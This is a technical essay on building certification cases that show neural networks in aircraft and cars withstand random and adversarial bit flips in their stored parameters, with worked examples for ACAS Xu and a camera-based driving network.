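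Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft and cars only indirectly, through amendments to the existing laws for those products. The Act's full title, as reproduced in the law firm VdA's *Are you Ready for the AI Act?*, lists Regulation 2018/1139 on aviation and Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144 on vehicles among the amended laws. When the European Commission writes detailed rules under those laws for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. In aviation, NPA 2025-07 is part of this process.

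Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within the system or in its surroundings. A random bit flip is a fault within the system. The article lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this resilience. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses, a requirement broad enough to include Rowhammer.

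The article then names particular attacks: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a summary of an unpublished European standard on AI cybersecurity, has the same list. The article limits model poisoning to pre-trained components used in training, so the term doesn't cover flipping bits in a finished network's parameters. The list isn't exhaustive, so such an attack isn't exempt, but the omission makes it easier for a manufacturer to work through every named attack without considering the parameters in memory.

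Some evaluators already expect certification to cover bit-flip attacks. Hettinga's *Laying the groundwork for robust AI certifications* describes work at the French research institute CEA-Leti that connects these attacks with future certification under the Act. The institute tested networks on 32-bit microcontrollers, small computers that store the parameters in their own flash memory. A handful of flips could severely degrade image networks. The researchers also used lasers and simulation to study faults that set a bit to 1, and showed that an attacker could use these faults to work out a protected network's parameters from its answers. Their interest in evaluation methods suggests that rules could include such tests, but no rule described here requires them.

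### The question that falls between safety and security

The safety and security teams can each do their work correctly without looking for the worst set of parameter bits. Suppose flipping one bit in a collision-avoidance network changes its output from "strong right" to "clear of conflict". At the highest estimated rate, radiation at 40,000 feet flips that bit about twice in a billion hours, and ECC reduces this to about twice in 100 billion. Without knowing about this bit, the safety team can treat a flip in any given bit as extremely improbable and rely on an independent monitor if it happens anyway, and the security team can conclude that an attacker has no route to the memory.

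Several rules are meant to connect safety and security work. ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to keep functional safety and cybersecurity specialists in communication, and the aviation security process takes the severity of each failure from the safety assessment. If both teams assume that corrupted parameters could have the worst possible effect, the lack of adversarial bit-error analysis does little harm, because they will demand strong memory protection regardless of which bits would do the most damage.

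In the image network that Stutz and colleagues tested, 160 chosen bit flips did far more damage than about 220,000 random ones. A security team that relies on evidence from random faults might therefore underestimate the harm an attacker could do and accept a small remaining attack route.

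## What a certification case for bit errors would contain

An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case under UL 4600, but it can also cover security. It could combine the safety and security teams' work on corrupted parameters in one argument, so each team could see what the other had assumed. No regulator appears to require such a case for adversarial bit errors, so the outline below is a proposal. It adds these errors to a published method for assuring machine learning.

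### Adding bit errors to AMLAS

The method is AMLAS, voluntary guidance from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for breaking a large claim into smaller ones that evidence can support directly. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a camera, and reports that the process produces 34 items of evidence.

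Hawkins's group define a machine-learning component as the trained model together with the hardware and software that run it, so corrupted memory is within the scope of their method, AMLAS. In practice, though, AMLAS concentrates on the model. Its safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). Engineers then verify those requirements with tests, formal proof or both, and the results hold for the parameters they verified. A case for bit errors must also show that the vehicle runs those same parameters or stays safe when it doesn't.

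That claim would fit in the deployment assumptions log, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes in a later version of AMLAS. Engineers use the log to record what must be true of the hardware and software libraries, and then check that it is.

The 2021 guidance also suggests that a car go by the majority result over several camera frames, but this would not protect against such errors, because a corrupted weight can make the majority wrong.

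### The order of the argument

| Part of the case | Claim | Who asks for it now |
|---|---|---|
| Function and hazards | Engineers know which wrong outputs are dangerous, and when | Safety rules, AMLAS |
| Storage and access | Only approved people and programs can change the parameters | Security rules, in general terms |
| Random error rate | Uncorrected flips are rarer than a stated limit | Safety rules |
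| Flip budget | An attacker can't flip more than a stated number of bits | Nobody |
| Search or proof | Engineers have looked for the worst flips within the budget | Nobody |
| Protections | The vehicle detects an error and reacts before it causes a hazard | Safety rules, for random faults |
| Closed-loop tests | The vehicle stays safe with the errors that get through | AMLAS requires integration tests, but not specifically with flipped bits |
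| Monitoring and recovery | The vehicle responds safely to faults in service | AMLAS |
| Re-approval | The evidence still holds after an update | AMLAS |

The account of storage must start at the training computer, because later checks miss any corruption that happened before the manufacturer signed the parameter file. The parameters are converted to the vehicle's number format, then pass through the signing system and the update server to the vehicle's long-term storage and finally its working memory. At each stage, the manufacturer should record who can write to the parameters and how it would detect a change. The reference copy for detecting changes must be the converted network that passed the tests.

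### Justifying the flip budget

The flip budget is the largest set of bit flips that the search or proof has to cover. For random errors, it follows from the error rate and from how often the vehicle checks its parameters. If particles strike independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and the vehicle checks and reloads every $T$ hours, two strikes fall between the same two checks about

$$\frac{\lambda^2T}{2}$$

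times an hour. By the earlier estimates, Supercombo would have up to $1.5\times10^{-3}$ flips an hour at sea level without ECC. With a check every second, two strikes would fall in the same interval about three times in ten billion hours. That is 3% of the ASIL D limit, so a budget of one strike would be reasonable. It must include every group of neighbouring bits that one particle can flip, which depends on the chip.

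ECC changes which errors the budget must include. If the computer stops using the network whenever ECC reports an error it can't correct, the smallest error that can go unnoticed is three flips in one word. A 64-bit word and its 8 check bits contain 59,640 sets of three bits. An 8-bit ACAS Xu network takes up 1,664 words, so the whole network has about 99 million such sets.

The adversarial budget has to be based on tests of the type of memory the vehicle uses. Zhang and colleagues' default of one corrupted parameter is too low for an attack like *ROBBIN*. They also exclude attackers who can write to memory directly.

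A manufacturer could run the strongest published Rowhammer attacks on samples of its production memory and count the flips that an attacker could place in the weights. It shouldn't lower the count even if the attack takes months to prepare, because once attackers have mapped the weak cells, they may be able to flip many of them between two checks of the memory.

The manufacturer would also have to judge how much margin to add for better attacks. The advance from GPUHammer to GPUThor took about a year, and even a tenfold margin would have been far too small to cover it. If the case has to allow for hundreds of flips, few networks are likely to tolerate that many, and the case must rely on detecting them.

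### Why an attack has no failure rate

Neutrons strike memory at a fairly steady average rate, whatever protection the vehicle has. Engineers can put that rate into a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual failures into the probability of an accident. According to Paterson's group, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) presents a safety-case template that uses fault trees for machine-learning components.

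Attacks don't happen at a steady rate. There may be none for ten years and then thousands in a week, after somebody publishes a working attack program, so a clean record is weak evidence about the future. Attackers also adapt to protections, and a method that works on one computer will probably work on its identical backup. The fault tree would treat those two failures as independent and greatly underestimate the chance of both happening. If engineers entered a probability of $10^{-9}$ for an attack, they would be guessing, even though the result would look precise.

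Two other claims can replace the rate. One concerns the attack routes: for example, the computer runs only signed software, no untrusted program shares its memory, and testers have tried to break in and failed. The other is a limit on the harm if an attacker gets through anyway:

$$\max_{s\in S}\;\max_{H(w,w')\le k}\;\text{harm}(w',s,T)\le h$$

$S$ is the set of driving or flight situations, $w'$ the stored parameters after up to $k$ bit flips, and $T$ the time between checks. The limit $h$ is the worst outcome the regulator will accept, such as a car drifting 30 centimetres before a backup takes over. The formula contains no probability. Calculating the harm from the worst $k$ flips is new compared with an assessment under ISO/SAE 21434.

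### Joining the safety and security arguments

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer terms, cites several methods for analysing the two together. In one of them, independent co-assurance, safety and security teams keep separate arguments and exchange results at agreed points. This would suit manufacturers whose teams already work separately. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) examines how companies, including carmakers, can build the security argument.

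The safety team would tell the security team which flips are most harmful and how quickly each leads to a hazard. The security team would say how many bits an attacker could flip and whether the attacker could repeat the flips after the computer reloads the weights. The teams' aims can conflict. Stopping the network after every memory error prevents it from using wrong weights, but it gives an attacker an easy way to shut the system down while the vehicle is moving fast. Reloading quickly is safest for the passengers, but it erases the evidence of an attack unless the computer first saves a copy of the corrupted memory.

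### A small collision-avoidance network

ACAS X systems update their advice about once a second. The most dangerous error would be advice that turns the aircraft towards another one. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) judge that wrong advice could be catastrophic. EASA's present limit on assurance levels would therefore probably rule out using a neural network to give this advice unless something independent checked it.

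An aircraft would need 45 of these networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time range, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). At 8 bits per parameter, together they would take up about 599 kilobytes. At 40,000 feet without ECC, they would have up to 0.011 bit flips an hour in total. A flipped bit could stay in an idle network for hours before an encounter required that network, so a check at take-off isn't enough.

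If the computer checks the network just before each run, and the run takes a millisecond, a flip can escape the check only during that millisecond. It then affects one piece of advice before the next check detects it. At the highest estimated rate, such flips would occur about 2.4 times in ten million hours without ECC and 2.4 times in a billion hours with it, even if the system ran throughout the flight.

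The lowest average share of parameters that the formal proofs showed to be safe was 98%. If that share held across all properties together, the first figure would fall to about five harmful flips in a billion hours. Engineers can't apply the same reduction to the second figure, because the proofs don't cover most of the errors that ECC leaves uncorrected.

Given the counterexamples, a manufacturer could claim only that an error in a parameter proved safe won't break the stated property. It would need to simulate encounters to find out whether bit flips in the other parameters cause collisions. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. A similar set would suit this test.

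Christensen and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence for a simplified version of the system. They run each network on every point in a grid of inputs and record in a table the points where its advice is wrong. In use, the table overrides the network at those points, so the combined system gives the right advice at every grid point. They match this result to several of EASA's verification objectives, but this is their own assessment, not a ruling by EASA. The table contains only mistakes the intact network makes, and a flipped bit in a weight could cause new ones that the table wouldn't correct.

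The grid makes a complete test of bit flips possible. Judging by their size, the horizontal networks have about 21,100 parameters each, or 675,000 bits, and each network has 53,792 grid points. At the measured speed of 20 microseconds per run, one processor could test every single-bit flip at every grid point in about 8.5 days for one network, or 340 days for all 40. Testing every pair of flips within the same 64-bit word would take about 29 years for all 40 networks, or 11 days on 1,000 processors.

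Nobody appears to have run such a test. It would cover every input the network receives in use, because the computer rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point. The test would not be practical for the full ACAS Xu system, because Christensen's group estimates that it would need about 1.2 billion points per network.

The evidence could therefore support claims about the random error rate, the effectiveness of the checks, and tolerance of single bit flips for the stated properties or grid points. Assessors would have to judge whether those properties describe safe advice in every situation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* notes that there was no proof that even the intact networks always prevent a collision. Assessors would also have to judge whether the attack routes are closed and whether the proof matches the aircraft's actual memory.

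In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues published templates for an ACAS Xu assurance case, based on a draft of the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard. They describe their work as a "free interpretation" of the draft, so the templates don't show what the final standard will require.

### A large camera-based driving network

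Zhao and colleagues have done part of the hazard analysis for Supercombo. They used STPA, a method that identifies unsafe control actions and the situations in which each is dangerous. The list of actions doesn't depend on what causes them, so the safety and security teams could share it. It covers collisions with the vehicle ahead and to the side, but leaves out needless hard braking, which could get the car hit from behind. A full case would need a longer list and a new search for each added hazard.

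The manufacturer could support the claim about random errors without finding the dangerous bits. With ECC, Supercombo would have up to $1.5\times10^{-5}$ uncorrected errors an hour at sea level. The car could meet the ASIL D limit of $10^{-8}$ an hour by reacting safely to all but about one in 1,500 of them. About 4,500 simulated runs without a failure would support this with 95% confidence, and would take 75 hours at a minute each. The runs would need a fair sample of errors and driving situations. The real requirement would be stricter, because other hardware faults count towards the same limit.

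The claim about attacks is much harder to support, because proof is infeasible and complete testing takes too long. Supercombo's convolution weights offer about 5.9 billion ways to flip two bits in the same memory word. At 20 runs a second, testing them all on one camera frame would take more than nine years. The manufacturer would have to rely on a search.

Engineers can test whether choosing the flips one at a time misses a more harmful pair by trying every pair of bits in the 100 weights that Zhao's group searched. There are about 5.1 million pairs, and trying them all on one frame would take 71 hours. This test would not find dangerous bits in lower-ranked weights.

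The next step is to run the driving simulation with the worst flips found and all the protections on. If $t_r$ is the time the car needs to check its parameters and respond, and $t_h$ is the shortest time from a flip to a hazard, the protections work only if

$$T+t_r<t_h$$

Zhao's group reports average times, but a certification case needs the shortest time. If the car relies on its driver to take over, $t_r$ includes the driver's reaction time. Hawkins and colleagues also want engineers to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automatic system too much.

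A checksum with a secret key over every parameter would make the case less dependent on the search. A search would still be needed, because a flip that the search missed might cause a hazard sooner than the estimated $t_h$.

For this network, the evidence could support the random error claim and show that, in the situations tested, the car withstands the flips the search found. The claim that the car withstands every attack within the budget would depend on judgement about how good the search is, how realistic the simulator is and how well the traffic situations were chosen.

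### Monitoring and re-approval

Under AMLAS, the vehicle must monitor the network's outputs and internal states while it runs, and respond safely when they are wrong. For bit errors, it should also record every failed check and every error that ECC couldn't correct, so that the manufacturer can test the estimated error rate. If a million cars with ECC each drove for an hour a day, the earlier estimates imply between one uncorrected error a week and 15 a day across the fleet. A much higher count would mean that the estimate was wrong, that a batch of memory was faulty, or that somebody was attacking the cars. The manufacturer should also review the flip budget when it learns of a stronger Rowhammer method, even if the records from its own cars show nothing unusual.

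Paterson and colleagues apply their deployment process to every update as well as the first release. An update that changes only the parameters leaves the hazards, the attack routes and the random error rate largely unchanged, but engineers must redo the search or proof on the network in its final form. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, conversion software quantizes a road-sign detector's weights for the car's computer, and engineers then repeat the verification on that computer.

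Repeating the computation need not take long. Running 400 driving simulations like those of Zhao's group would take less than seven hours at one minute each. The 165 ACAS Xu tasks of Zhang's group would take at most about 180 hours, including those that reached the time limit.

### Who wants this evidence and who objects

Zhao and colleagues call for future safety assessments of autonomous vehicles to cover faults in parameters. Hettinga reports that CEA-Leti also connects its tests with certification. Both groups develop such tests, so their support is unsurprising. EASA could already ask for this evidence through a certification review item, a document in which it raises a particular issue with one applicant.

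Nobody seems to have published a detailed argument against requiring bit-error analysis for approval. Airbus's doubts about a further neutron test after the Qantas accident don't apply to simulation, where engineers choose which bit to flip. Zhang's group advises against formal proof for large floating-point networks, but that isn't an argument against searching them for harmful bit errors.

The stronger objection on cost is that a manufacturer would need a simulator that represents its vehicle well, Rowhammer tests on its own memory, and specialists from two teams to review the results after each update. A regulator could reasonably accept a shorter case, without the search, for a flight computer that runs no outside software and checks a small network before every use. That case would cover the hazards, the access to memory, the random error rate and the protections.
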